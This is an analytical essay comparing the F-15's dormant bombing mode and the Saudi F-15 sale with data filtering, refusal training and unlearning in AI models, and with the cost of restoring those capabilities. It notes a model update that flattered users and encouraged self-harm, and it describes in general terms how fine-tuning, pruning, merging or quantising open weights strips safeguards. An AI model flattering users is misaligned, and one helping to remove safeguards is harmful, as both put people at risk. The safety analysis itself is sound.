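# Can a Capability Withheld by Design Be Restored? The F-15's Ground-Attack Mode and the Removal of Dangerous Capabilities from AI Models

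## What it means to withhold a capability, in an aircraft and in an AI model

Designers sometimes leave a capability out of a system, or build it in and then leave it unused. A combat aircraft can carry bombing equipment for its entire service life and never drop a bomb. A company that trains a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can keep the literature on dangerous viruses out of the training text. The question is how hard the capability is to restore if somebody later wants it. The answer matters to AI developers because they now rely on such limits to stop general-purpose models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and anyone can download and change some of those models.

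The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats a stricter definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Neither definition requires anyone to use the capability. *Capabilities* (2024), which analyses the concept across many fields, lists as one hallmark of a capability that it may or may not be realised.

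The definitions leave open which conditions count. A model that cannot answer a question today, but could after an afternoon of further training, arguably fails the "if it tried" test, but nobody worried about misuse would call it harmless for that reason. When the question is what someone can restore, a capability is best understood as what a system can do under some obtainable conditions, whether or not its owner normally uses or allows it. How obtainable those conditions are depends mostly on the resources they require.

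### Four kinds of limit

Limits on a capability come in at least four kinds.

1. **Left unused by policy.** The US Air Force kept the F-15C fighter for air combat although it could drop bombs, while a later derivative (a new system made by modifying an earlier one), the F-15E, made ground attack a main role.
2. **Present but blocked by access controls.** A company runs a model on its own servers, and a separate filter stops questions about nerve agents before they reach it.
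3. **Removed from a finished system.** A developer retrains a completed model until it no longer answers questions on a chosen subject.
4. **Never built in or never learned.** The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and fungi among them) out of its training data, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe.

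People use "withheld" for all four, though they differ in how hard they are to reverse. Ending a policy takes an order. Getting past an access control takes a password or a trick. Restoring something removed takes parts or retraining, and adding something that was never there may take a development programme. This ranking is only a first guess, since a removed part can be trivial to refit and a subject a model was never trained on may be quick to teach. Still, the distinction shows that the F-15C is an awkward guide to AI, because its bombing mode was there all along, while the strongest claims about AI models concern knowledge that was never there.

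### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Numbers called weights record the strength of each connection. During training, the model predicts pieces of text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the weights hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or French history. The first difference from an aircraft is that no single line in the file of weights contains the chemistry, whereas a mechanic can point to the bomb rack. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that models lack the internal organisation that would let a developer cleanly remove one capability after training.

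To build an AI model, developers first collect and clean a very large body of text. Pretraining on this text is by far the largest stage. Bengio and colleagues describe runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning, a much smaller stage, trains the base model further on chosen examples or on human ratings of its answers until it behaves like a useful assistant. According to Rathi and Radford, pretraining gives the model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training mostly draws them out in a usable form. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters, to form a complete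 system.

Each technique for limiting a model acts at a particular point in this sequence.

In *data filtering*, the developer removes material on a chosen subject before pretraining so that the model does not learn it. Deciding what to remove is difficult because the same virology paper may help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. Filtering also controls only the training data, which is not quite the same as controlling what the model learns, so any claim that a model never learned a capability has to be tested. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has passed as harmless.

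*Refusal training* is a form of fine-tuning. It teaches the model to decline certain requests, while the underlying knowledge stays in the weights.

*Unlearning* also works on a model that has finished pretraining, but it targets knowledge or skill as well as behaviour. The developer changes the weights so that the model no longer shows what it knew about the target. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, groups them by intention. Some try to erase the knowledge itself. One example is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on a text, whereas ordinary training adjusts them to reduce it. Other methods aim only to control behaviour, without trying to remove the internal traces of the knowledge. The survey's example is representation misdirection, which disrupts the model's internal signals when the subject comes up. Both kinds are called unlearning, and a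 method intended to erase knowledge does not necessarily do so.

The forget domain is the subject on which filtering or unlearning should lower a model's performance, and the retain domain is everything on which performance should stay the same. A result on one domain means little without the other, because a developer could eliminate performance on the forget domain by deleting the whole model.

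These techniques fit the four kinds of limit only imperfectly. Data filtering belongs with capabilities never learned, and unlearning, at least in its aim, with capabilities removed. Refusal training is harder to place. Maiwald and colleagues group it with unlearning because both change the weights after pretraining, but its effect is closer to an access control, since it leaves the knowledge in the model and only blocks access to it. They also describe a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the network during pretraining so that the developer can remove that part before release. They count this as preventing a capability, although one could equally say that the model learned it and then lost it. The developer can also keep both versions, the full one for trusted users and the reduced one for everybody else.

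### What changes when the weights are public

A developer can keep a model's weights private and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through such an interface without giving them the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. Such a model is not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training data and training code private.

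A company that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot undo the release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it published that model's weights. A hosting site can take down its own copy, which deters casual users, but copies on other people's machines keep working. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in much the same position as someone who had downloaded an open model.

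Once the weights are published, it also matters where each limit is applied. A filter that screens questions is separate software, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering shape the weights themselves, so their effects are present in every copy. Whether those effects last depends on what the new owner does. The usual way to remove them is fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list several others, including deleting selected connections, merging the model with another one, and storing its weights at lower precision. Sometimes the owner can get around a limit without changing the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that data filtering limits what a model knows but doesn't stop it from using a document supplied with the question.

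Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" to mean how much further training it takes to undo a safeguard. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make undoing them laborious.

### Recovery cost

To compare limits on such different machines one needs a common measure. Recovery cost is the data, computation or money that somebody needs to bring a withheld capability back, and it is often useful to express it as a share of what the original system cost:

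recovery cost (as a share) = cost of restoring the capability ÷ cost of making the original system

Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model and keeps organic chemistry out of the data. An outsider downloads the weights, spends $150,000 collecting and cleaning chemistry texts, and spends another $50,000 on computing to fine-tune the model on them. The model now does as well at chemistry as it would have without the filtering. The recovery cost is $200,000 ÷ $100 million, or 0.2 per cent of the training cost. If only the computing is counted, it is 0.05 per cent. The result also depends on which original cost is used. For an aircraft, that could be the price of a single airframe or the cost of the whole development programme, and the two would give very different percentages.

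A share also does not show who can afford the restoration. For a model that cost $1 million, the same 0.2 per cent would be $2,000, which a hobbyist could afford. The absolute sum is therefore worth having alongside the share, which shows how much of the original effort the restorer does not have to repeat.

"Restored" also needs a definition. Maiwald and colleagues consider a filtered model's performance recovered when it matches that of an unfiltered model on the same test. They measure the computation this takes and convert it into dollars of chip rental. Because they test the model only at intervals during fine-tuning, their estimate is a range. The standard is clear, but it requires an otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison, which the public seldom gets. They note that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering. The standard may also be stricter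 than necessary. Someone with a single task in mind might be content to recover four-fifths of the lost performance, perhaps for much less than four-fifths of the price.

Research on unlearning has a related measure with a different denominator. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes relearn time, the number of passes through the forgotten data that a model needs to regain its old accuracy. The Anamnesis Index divides the unlearned model's relearn time by that of a model retrained without the data, and treats accuracy within a set margin of the original as good enough. If the unlearned model needs 2 passes and the retrained model needs 20, the index is 0.1, a sign that much of the knowledge was still there. An index close to 1 means that the unlearned model relearns about as slowly as one that never knew the subject. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence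 Delay* (2026) proposes a newer measure based on how quickly an unlearned model converges when fine-tuned on the forgotten data, and makes a long delay the goal of unlearning.

A capability can be entirely absent from a model and still be easy to add, so the index and the recovery cost are not interchangeable. The index concerns whether any trace of the old knowledge survives, while the recovery cost concerns how much work it takes to get the capability, from traces or from scratch. In the invented example, the model may contain no trace of organic chemistry, and an index of 1 would be compatible with a recovery cost of 0.2 per cent, because a model that already reads English and knows physics has most of what it needs to learn chemistry.

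The guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ* use the same kind of ratio to determine when a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of a provider. The modification must use more than one-third of the original training computation. The outsider in the example uses 0.05 per cent, far below that threshold.

### Restored by whom?

These figures mean little unless we know who is trying to restore the capability. If a model has a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, the company that made the model can switch the filter off in a minute. A licensed customer, who can reach the model only through the company's interface, can't switch it off and has to find a prompt that gets past it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter. The filter is therefore nearly worthless against the company and the person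 with the weights, but possibly quite good against the customer.

After unlearning, the original maker may still have a copy of the weights from before the procedure. If so, it can recover the capability with almost no effort, while someone who downloaded the model has to fine-tune it. An aircraft manufacturer has a similar advantage because it holds the drawings and the software, and an air force that bought the finished aircraft may have neither.

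Tse and colleagues divide the people who might have a copy of a model into four tiers. Ordinary users run the model unmodified and rely on published tricks. Skilled developers have a single multi-chip computer and freely available fine-tuning tools. Professional teams can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and money comparable to the developer's. Access to data may separate these groups as sharply as computing power does. Maiwald and colleagues caution that estimates of fine-tuning cost assume the restorer has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it. That assumption is safe for chemistry textbooks but may not be for closely held weapons research, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data is.

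The tiers interact, so working out a separate recovery cost for each is not enough. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download and run directly. The first restoration may cost $200,000, and each later one only the price of a download. An air force that restores a bombing mode can reuse the design work and the software, but each further aircraft still needs its own parts and a crew who know how to use them.

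## How the F-15's unused bombing mode became the F-15E

The F-15 Eagle is a twin-engined American fighter that McDonnell Douglas designed at the end of the 1960s and the US Air Force has flown since the mid-1970s. Its job was air superiority, which means defeating enemy aircraft so that friendly aircraft and troops can operate. The single-seat F-15A and two-seat F-15B came first, and the improved F-15C and F-15D followed in 1979. All four could drop bombs, but most American squadrons never used that capability. The F-15E Strike Eagle, which fights other aircraft and attacks ground targets, reached the Air Force in 1988.

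The history of the 1960s suggests that the Air Force knew about the early F-15's ground-attack capability, wrote requirements for it, and then decided not to use it. Two popular stories contradict this. In one, the Air Force's F-15 project office worked to the slogan "Not a pound for air to ground" and produced a pure fighter. In the other, McDonnell Douglas quietly put a basic ground-attack capability into the design although the Air Force had no interest in one. If either were true, the F-15E would be a case of someone adding a capability that the Air Force had tried to keep out.

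### What the early F-15 could do against ground targets

Steve Ritchie, an American ace of the Vietnam War, flew a demonstrator for the F-15E in August 1983. In *An Eagle for All Arenas* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1983), he wrote that the older F-15A had been able to dive-bomb by sight since it entered service. Its weapons computer contained air-to-ground logic, and its head-up display, a glass plate that shows flight and weapon data over the pilot's view ahead, gave cues for releasing bombs. Engineers had also developed and tested the bomb racks.

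*Be Afraid of the Dark* (Davies, 2023), a history of the F-15E, explains how the F-15's bomb aiming worked. A falling bomb keeps the forward speed of the aircraft that dropped it, so the pilot has to release it well before the target. With older sights, which had a fixed mark, the pilot planned a height, speed and dive angle in advance and had to match all three at the release point. The F-15's computer instead continuously calculated where a bomb released at that instant would land, using the aircraft's speed and height and the distance to the ground measured by radar. The head-up display showed a line with a small circle at its foot marking that place, and the pilot flew the circle onto the target and released the bomb.

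The radar could also map the ground ahead. Davies says this let the pilot find and mark targets at night or in bad weather, whereas Ritchie describes only visual dive-bombing in the early aircraft. Ritchie's narrower description is probably the safer guide to what a pilot could have done in practice, since the manufacturers later spent a great deal of money on sharper maps.

### Who asked for it

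According to the Air Force historian Jacob Neufeld, writing in Air Power History (2001), officials in the Defense Department's research office told the planners of the new fighter in 1965 that they would get study money only if they presented it as a multipurpose aircraft. Several generals wanted a specialised air-combat fighter. They disguised the project by stressing ground attack in their proposals, and obtained $1 million from a budget line for close-support aircraft, which attack enemy forces near friendly troops. So at the start the Air Force was, if anything, overstating its interest in bombing.

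The first round of studies produced a design weighing more than 60,000 pounds, which Neufeld does not regard as an air superiority fighter. By the spring of 1968, the Navy was promoting a new fighter of its own, and the Air Force had concluded that its best chance of getting an aircraft was to ask for one that could beat Soviet fighters. In May, the Air Force chief of staff told a Senate committee that the aircraft would be an air superiority fighter. In August, the revised plan reduced ground attack to "a secondary or bonus status".

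Ground attack can fairly be called a "bonus" because the powerful engines and large wing that a fighter needs to climb fast and turn hard also let it carry bombs. Neufeld calls this a "fallout" capability because, for little extra cost, the design had enough fuel, weapons and electronics for many kinds of ground attack. In Neufeld's judgement, the Air Force advertised air superiority while actually developing a successor to the F-4 Phantom, its existing multipurpose fighter.

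The dates don't fit the story that the contractor quietly added the ground-attack capability. The Air Force already had ground-attack requirements for the aircraft in June 1969, when it offered to relax some of them while the Defense Department was pressing for a lower price. McDonnell Douglas did not win the contract until that December. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ascendent Eagle* (2013), a panel convened by Major General Arthur Agan in 1965 had already decided to build the best possible air-to-air fighter first, which the Air Force could later modify to drop bombs. Davies differs from Neufeld on who applied the pressure, writing that Congress obliged the Air Force to buy some ground-attack capability, but neither traces that capability to the manufacturer.

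The word "quietly" does fit a later period. After winning the contract, McDonnell Douglas studied several new roles for the F-15, though the Air Force showed little interest in them. The popular account may have misdated this work to the original design.

The slogan is more accurate as a rule about weight than as a description of the aircraft. An engineer could follow "not a pound" almost exactly and still deliver an aircraft that could bomb, because computer logic and display symbols weigh nothing, bomb racks can be removed, and the engines and wing were already there for air combat.

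### Why American squadrons left it alone

Ritchie wrote that the Air Force first intended a dual role for the F-15 and then dropped it. The early aircraft made few flights, partly because of parts shortages and engine trouble. With so few training flights, a pilot could become highly skilled at one kind of mission but hardly at two, so Air Force leaders assigned the F-15 to air combat alone. Ritchie had campaigned for specialisation and was delighted by the decision. His statement that the dual role came first is more credible because it does not help his case for specialisation.

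The limit therefore lay in orders and training programmes, so it affected the squadrons' capability rather than the aircraft's. A squadron that never practised bombing could not have done it well at a day's notice, even with working computers and bomb racks in storage. Lifting the limit would have required training flights as well as a new order.

There is little evidence that American crews ever used the mode. Davies says "a few specialised units" were exceptions to the air-to-air rule but doesn't name them. The official account, the Air Force Flight Test Center's *February 24, 1984*, gives only air-to-air roles for the models before the F-15E.

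Better evidence comes from Israel, which needed a long-range aircraft and had nothing else in the 1980s that could match the F-15. On 1 October 1985, eight Israeli F-15s attacked the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Tunis. Six F-15Ds carried one GBU-15 guided bomb each. Two F-15Cs followed and struck the ruins with six unguided Mk 82 bombs each. Guided bombs correct their course after release, so the F-15Cs' unguided bombs are much better evidence of how well the original aiming computer worked. Israel also developed its F-15s' ground-attack capability over the years, and the aircraft that flew to Tunis may have been modified. Still, the raid showed that air-superiority F-15s could carry out a long-range bombing mission three years before the first production F-15E reached the US Air Force.

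### From a requirement study to a squadron

The American change of mind began with the F-111, the Air Force's main aircraft for attacking targets far behind enemy lines at night and in bad weather. Europe had only two wings of about seventy F-111s each. Soviet fighter radars were getting better at spotting aircraft that flew low to hide, and the F-111 could do little to defend itself. In 1978 the Air Force began the Tactical All-Weather Requirements Study to find an aircraft that would first supplement the F-111 and later replace it.

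The original reason for restricting the F-15 was also becoming weaker. Ritchie reported that by 1982, 70.9 per cent of the fleet was fully mission capable, a higher share than for any other American fighter. Even so, the Air Force looked for a new version of the F-15 rather than ordering its existing squadrons to start bombing.

McDonnell Douglas had a head start, partly by accident. In the early 1970s one of its engineers, Frank Laacke, had designed fuel tanks that fitted flush against the sides of the fuselage under the wings, because ordinary external tanks slowed the fighter's acceleration too much. These conformal tanks went from drawing board to aircraft in a year. The Air Force turned down the company's proposals for versions that carried cameras or radar-jamming equipment, but it liked the extra fuel and ordered that every F-15C be able to carry the tanks. The tanks were also strong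 enough to carry bombs, although the mountings and the airframe had to be altered to bear the extra weight.

In 1979 the company joined with Hughes, which made the F-15's radar, to build a demonstrator out of an early two-seat F-15. The modified aircraft first flew on 8 July 1980. The two firms paid for the work themselves, and Jim Caldwell of McDonnell told Ritchie that they had spent about $50 million on the processing that the new radar needed. General Wilbur Creech, who ran Tactical Air Command, could not officially approach the company, but according to Davies he let it know unofficially that the Air Force would welcome a proposal.

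Releasing bombs safely was harder than mounting them. In the disturbed air around the conformal tanks, some weapons floated after release and bounced back against the aircraft. Engineers solved part of the problem by changing the shape and angle of the bomb pylons. For the remaining cases, they could only restrict the speeds and dive angles at which pilots could release certain weapons. In an early trial, the demonstrator dropped sixteen 500-pound bombs in a single pass, and in a later one it dropped twenty-two. On another flight, after a radar engineer bet that the system could not hit a tank turret, the test pilot dropped a practice bomb that bent the hatch handle.

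The Air Force announced a formal contest in 1981 called Enhanced Tactical Fighter, which it soon renamed Dual-Role Fighter. The F-15's rival was General Dynamics' F-16XL, a lengthened version of the smaller F-16 with a new wing. By the time test flying ended in April 1983, the F-15 team had made more than 200 flights, tried sixteen arrangements of weapons, and taken off at weights above 75,000 pounds.

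The contest may not have been even. According to NASA's *Elegance in Flight* (2015), a history of the F-16XL, the Air Force's senior leaders "really wanted" the F-15E. General Dynamics argued that the Air Force could use both aircraft, but Congress would pay for only one. Dick Banholzer, the Air Force pilot who evaluated the F-15, later told Davies that his side had an almost complete radar and real hardware to fly, while the F-16XL had no radar and an underpowered engine, and much of it existed only on paper. Banholzer was not neutral, but the difference in readiness was real, and it came from the years of company-funded work.

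On 24 February 1984 the Air Force chose the F-15. General Charles Gabriel, the chief of staff, called its dual-role capabilities "clearly superior", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1984) reported. The plan covered 392 two-seat F-15s that the Air Force already intended to buy, so the changes would go into new aircraft rather than the existing fleet. The first F-15E flew on 11 December 1986. A training wing in Arizona received the first production aircraft in April 1988, and the type became operational in September 1989, eleven years after the requirement study began. By 2001 the Air Force had received 236 of the planned 392.

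### What the F-15E inherited and what was new

| Feature | Early F-15 | F-15E |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Large wing, ample lift and internal space | Same basic shape, stronger structure, new rear fuselage |
| Engines | Two, with thrust to spare for heavy loads | Two, with digital control and, in later aircraft, more thrust |
| Radar | Large dish, simple ground map, ranging for bombs | Large dish, high-resolution ground map |
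| Bomb aiming | Computed impact point on the head-up display | The same principle, plus attack on a target the crew cannot see |
| Crew | Pilot; second seat in the B and D, mainly for training | Pilot and weapon systems officer |
| Night equipment | Provision for a sensor | Two LANTIRN pods |
| Places for bombs | Racks on the ordinary weapon stations | Additional stations on the conformal tanks |

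The most valuable thing the F-15E inherited from the F-15 was spare physical capacity, none of it specific to bombing. By Ritchie's figures, an F-15 at its maximum weight of 68,000 pounds needed 3,500 feet of runway to take off, only 1,400 feet more than an unloaded one at 42,000 pounds. The nose already housed an unusually large radar dish, chosen to detect distant aircraft, and the fuselage had room for more electronics.

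The F-15E inherited some handicaps from the F-15. Its large wing helped it turn but gave the crew a rough ride in the thick, turbulent air near the ground, where it would spend much of its time. Ritchie dismissed the complaint, and Banholzer found that a full load of fuel and bombs smoothed the ride. The limited range was harder to dismiss. Davies gives the demonstrator a combat radius of about 680 nautical miles even with conformal tanks, more than 30 per cent short of the requirement. The Air Force accepted that the F-15E would not reach the F-111's most distant targets, in exchange for an aircraft that could fight its way to the others.

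The new radar was the largest single advance. It collected echoes as the aircraft flew, and a computer combined them into a picture much sharper than a single sweep of the dish could give. On Ritchie's flight the radar showed separate oil tanks from seventy miles away. At thirteen miles it could distinguish objects eight and a half feet apart, enough to pick out the nose and tail of a parked aircraft. Each picture took four to six seconds to make.

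This meant the pilot no longer had to see the target through the head-up display, as the F-15A's computed impact point required. The F-15E's crew could map an area from a distance, freeze the picture, place a cursor on a railway junction or a bridge, and then go in low with the radar silent. About ten seconds before release, the radar came back on to measure height above the ground, and the computer calculated when to drop the bomb. Ritchie made a simulated attack of this kind on a railway junction in Illinois.

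One person could not easily do all this while flying fast near the ground, so the second seat mattered. The weapon systems officer used four screens and two hand controllers to work the radar and other sensors and to choose targets. The early two-seat F-15s already had the space, but Air Force crews and company engineers used a simulator to design the station more or less from scratch.

The two LANTIRN (Low-Altitude Navigation and Targeting Infrared for Night) pods hung outside the aircraft. One held an infrared camera, whose picture appeared on the head-up display, and a radar that let the pilot follow the terrain at very low altitude. The other tracked a target and marked it with a laser for guided bombs.

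Early advocates underestimated how much the F-15's structure would have to change. Ritchie expected stronger parts to add about thirty-four pounds, and the 1984 announcement described the changes as minor. The finished F-15E had a redesigned rear fuselage and an airframe rated for 8,000 flying hours, twice the original rating of earlier models.

### What the change cost

Development budgets give a first estimate of the recovery cost. For the original aircraft, GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, recorded an official research and development figure of $1,754 million in about 1972, which left out $244 million for improving the engine. Developing the F-15E cost $270 million, against $470 million for the F-16XL, and the gap helped to decide the contest. At face value, then:

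$270 million ÷ $1,754 million = about 15 per cent

That percentage is too high, because American consumer prices in 1984 were roughly two and a half times their 1972 level. If the GAO figure is in 1972 dollars, the original development cost about $4.4 billion in 1984 dollars, and the share falls to about 6 per cent. The true share depends on when the Air Force spent the money. Including the $50 million that the companies spent on the radar raises the share to about 7 per cent, or 18 per cent without the inflation adjustment.

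Designing the new version cost much less than designing the F-15, but every additional aircraft needed its own expensive equipment. Both the magazine's 1984 report and Aviation Week (1984) put the cost of modifying the 392 aircraft at $1.5 billion, or about $3.8 million each. Neither report breaks the sum down, so it may include the development money. Neufeld's history in Air Power History gives a 1971 price of $6.2 million for a single F-15, excluding its share of research, spares and support. The modification cost about 60 per cent of that price before adjusting for inflation and about a quarter after.

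The F-15's spare lift, power and room, along with the company's early work, probably saved far more money than the few lines of dormant bombing logic in its computer. The F-16 was already a multirole aircraft, yet adapting it for long-range attack as the F-16XL would have cost about 70 per cent more than adapting the F-15. It needed a new wing and a longer fuselage to carry the fuel and weapons.

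In 1984, the Air Force's $270 million mostly bought an ability that no earlier F-15 had, which was to find a small target hundreds of miles away, at night or through cloud, and hit it without the crew ever seeing it directly. The money was not needed to bring the early F-15's bombing mode into use, because only policy held that mode back. The Air Force would have had to issue an order, fit racks it had already tested, and give pilots time to practise, but it would not have had to develop a new aircraft.

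## Fighters sold or built without ground-attack equipment

The US Air Force could lift its own restriction on the early F-15 whenever it chose. When Saudi Arabia bought sixty F-15s in 1978, however, the American government withheld equipment that would have made them better bombers, and the Saudis needed American help to add it. The Saudi sale is therefore a harder test of whether a limit on an aircraft lasts.

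In 1978, American law let Congress block a large arms sale if both houses voted against it within thirty days, and many members feared that Saudi F-15s would threaten Israel. On 9 May, Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, tried to reassure them in a letter to Senator John Sparkman. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, later quoted Brown's assurance that Saudi Arabia had not asked for any other systems that could "increase range or enhance the ground attack capability of the F-15", and that the United States did not intend to sell it any. The Senate then approved the sale by 54 votes to 44, according to *The AWACS Sale* (1981), a Heritage Foundation paper.

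Brown had stated an intention, with no end date and no procedure for changing it. The Saudi foreign minister nevertheless told Brown that month that the Saudis accepted it, according to briefing notes for Reagan administration officials in the Reagan Library's *AWACS Background Material*. It is less clear whether the Saudis had originally wanted the equipment. Bents (1995), in *The Sale of US Military Aircraft to Saudi Arabia*, writes that the administration won Congress over by removing bomb racks, refuelling equipment and advanced missiles from the package, which fits poorly with Brown's statement that nobody had requested such things.

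The promise restricted how far the Saudi F-15s could fly and how much they could carry, but they could still bomb. According to the same briefing notes, they could "in theory" strike targets in Israel exactly as delivered, though Israeli air defences would have inflicted heavy losses on the attackers. The promise did not cover the rest of the Saudi air force. In the November 1979 *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, Brown (1979) supported selling the Saudis laser-guided bombs and Maverick missiles, both used against ground targets.

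### Tanks, tankers and bomb racks

In a secret memorandum of April 1980, *Military Relations with Saudi Arabia*, Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski, listed the three items that Brown had specifically ruled out: conformal fuel tanks, KC-135 aerial refueling tankers, and multiple ejection bomb racks, which hold several bombs at one attachment point. An aircraft without these racks carries far fewer bombs.

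By then the Saudis wanted all three kinds of equipment, along with airborne radar and better missiles. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the additions would extend the F-15's range from 450 to 1,000 miles, putting all of Israel within reach.

Most of Carter's advisers wanted to tell the Saudis that the administration would consult Congress about the fuel tanks after the November election. Brown and Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, had both worked on the 1978 sale and were sceptical. They thought Congress might still react badly, and that a leak would do political damage. Carter approved the message but wrote on the memorandum that the Saudis "must not be misled" about the chances of approval.

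In June, Brown, Brzezinski and the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, considered the items separately over lunch. The State Department's *Saudi Arabia*, a collection of declassified records, reports that they decided the bomb racks were "out for now" and left the question of the fuel tanks open. They would go ahead with KC-130 tankers with refuelling booms if the administration first consulted Congress intensively and offered Israel the same aircraft.

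Before anyone had formally asked Congress, 68 of the 100 senators signed a letter that quoted Brown's assurance and urged Carter to refuse the request. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, signed although he had supported the original sale. Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, also opposed the request, but he would not sign because the letter ruled out approving it later. The State Department announced that no decision was imminent.

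After losing the election, Carter decided in principle to supply the equipment. Brown explained the reversal in a 1981 television interview reported by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. He conceded that he had given Congress a written promise, but argued that after the fall of the Shah of Iran the Saudis needed the equipment to protect their oilfields from the new Iranian government. That can only be part of the explanation, because the Shah fell early in 1979 and Brown was still ruling out the racks in June 1980. Between June and the reversal, Iraq and Iran went to war, and the election removed the political risk of an early announcement.

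President Reagan's administration took over the request and enlarged it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger presented the package at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Military and Technical Implications of the Proposed Sale to Saudi Arabia* (1981) hearings. It consisted of five AWACS radar aircraft with their ground equipment, conformal fuel tanks, Sidewinder air-to-air missiles and tanker aircraft, but no bomb racks. Weinberger justified the tanks and tankers as defensive because they would let F-15s based in the west and south-west of the country fight over the eastern oilfields if an enemy had knocked out the bases there.

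The House of Representatives voted 301 to 111 against the package. By law, Congress could block it only if the Senate rejected it too, and Bents credits Reagan's last-minute lobbying of a few senators with saving it.

| Item | Brown's assurance, 1978 | June 1980 | Reagan's package, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal fuel tanks | No intention to sell | Undecided | 101 sets |
| Tankers | No intention to sell KC-135s | KC-130s with booms, on conditions | Six, based on the Boeing 707, with an option on two more |
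| Multiple ejection bomb racks | No intention to sell | "Out for now" | None |

The administration thus gave up the limit on range but kept at least part of the limit on ground attack. Saudi Arabia never needed the KC-135 that Brown had named, because the tankers in the package, which entered Saudi service later in the 1980s, did the same job. According to *The AWACS Sale*, the first six F-15s were due to reach Saudi Arabia in January 1982, so on that schedule the promise about range had lapsed before they arrived.

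Money was not much of an obstacle. The sixty F-15s cost $2.5 billion and the 101 sets of tanks $110 million:

$110 million ÷ $2,500 million = 4.4 per cent

For that share of the original price, or somewhat less after inflation, the tanks increased the distance at which an F-15 could fight by 70 to 80 per cent. The tankers cost $2.4 billion, nearly as much as the fighters, but that price included training, spares and three years of maintenance, and the tankers could also refuel the AWACS and the smaller F-5 fighters.

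### What kept the limit in place

The Saudis had the money and would have the aircraft by 1982, but *The AWACS Sale* judged that they could not adapt the conformal tanks to carry bombs without American approval and assistance. That would explain why the administration could sell the tanks and still maintain that it was not selling a bomber.

The Saudis depended on the United States for much more than the tanks. Reagan's officials wrote that the Saudis would need continued American support to fight for long in all but minor conflicts. In the mid-1990s, by Bents's count, McDonnell Douglas still had 800 employees in the country working on the F-15 and other projects, with 400 more on the way. If the Saudi government had modified its aircraft against American wishes, it would have risked losing the technicians and spare parts that kept them flying. In this respect Saudi Arabia was more like a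 customer who uses an AI model through a company's interface than someone who has downloaded the weights.

Congress was a less dependable barrier than its letters suggest. Sixty-eight senators could embarrass a president into waiting, but blocking a sale took a majority in both houses, and the 1981 package went through even though one house voted heavily against it. The threat of a fight in Congress probably restrained sales more than the votes did. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Equip Saudi Air Force With Top F-15s* (1990) reported that the Reagan administration had considered selling the Saudis the F-15E around 1985 but dropped the idea to avoid such a fight.

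None of this could stop the Saudis from buying a bomber elsewhere. Stolarow (1978), in *The Sale of Sixty F-15s to Saudi Arabia*, had warned the Senate on behalf of GAO that if the United States refused the sale, the Saudis could turn to another supplier, probably France, and the United States would have less influence over the region's military balance. Reagan's briefing notes listed a second possibility, the European Tornado.

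In 1985, after supporters of Israel in Congress had blocked a sale of more F-15s, Saudi Arabia chose 48 Tornados from Britain, some of them interceptors and others built for ground attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985), the State Department then dropped its plans to sell more F-15s. Bents writes that Britain had made its offer with American permission. The limit on the Saudi F-15s remained in place, but Saudi Arabia would still have a modern strike aircraft, and the United States had given up some of its say over how the Saudis could use one.

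### The F-15S and the F-15SA

For a few more years the United States would not enlarge the Saudi F-15 fleet. *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater* (Fitzwater, 1987) announced twelve more F-15Cs and F-15Ds, but only to replace lost aircraft one for one.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 changed the argument. Within weeks, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney flew to Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times reported that he was ready to negotiate the sale of F-15Es. A Saudi source told the paper that before the crisis such an offer would have driven Congress "right up the wall".

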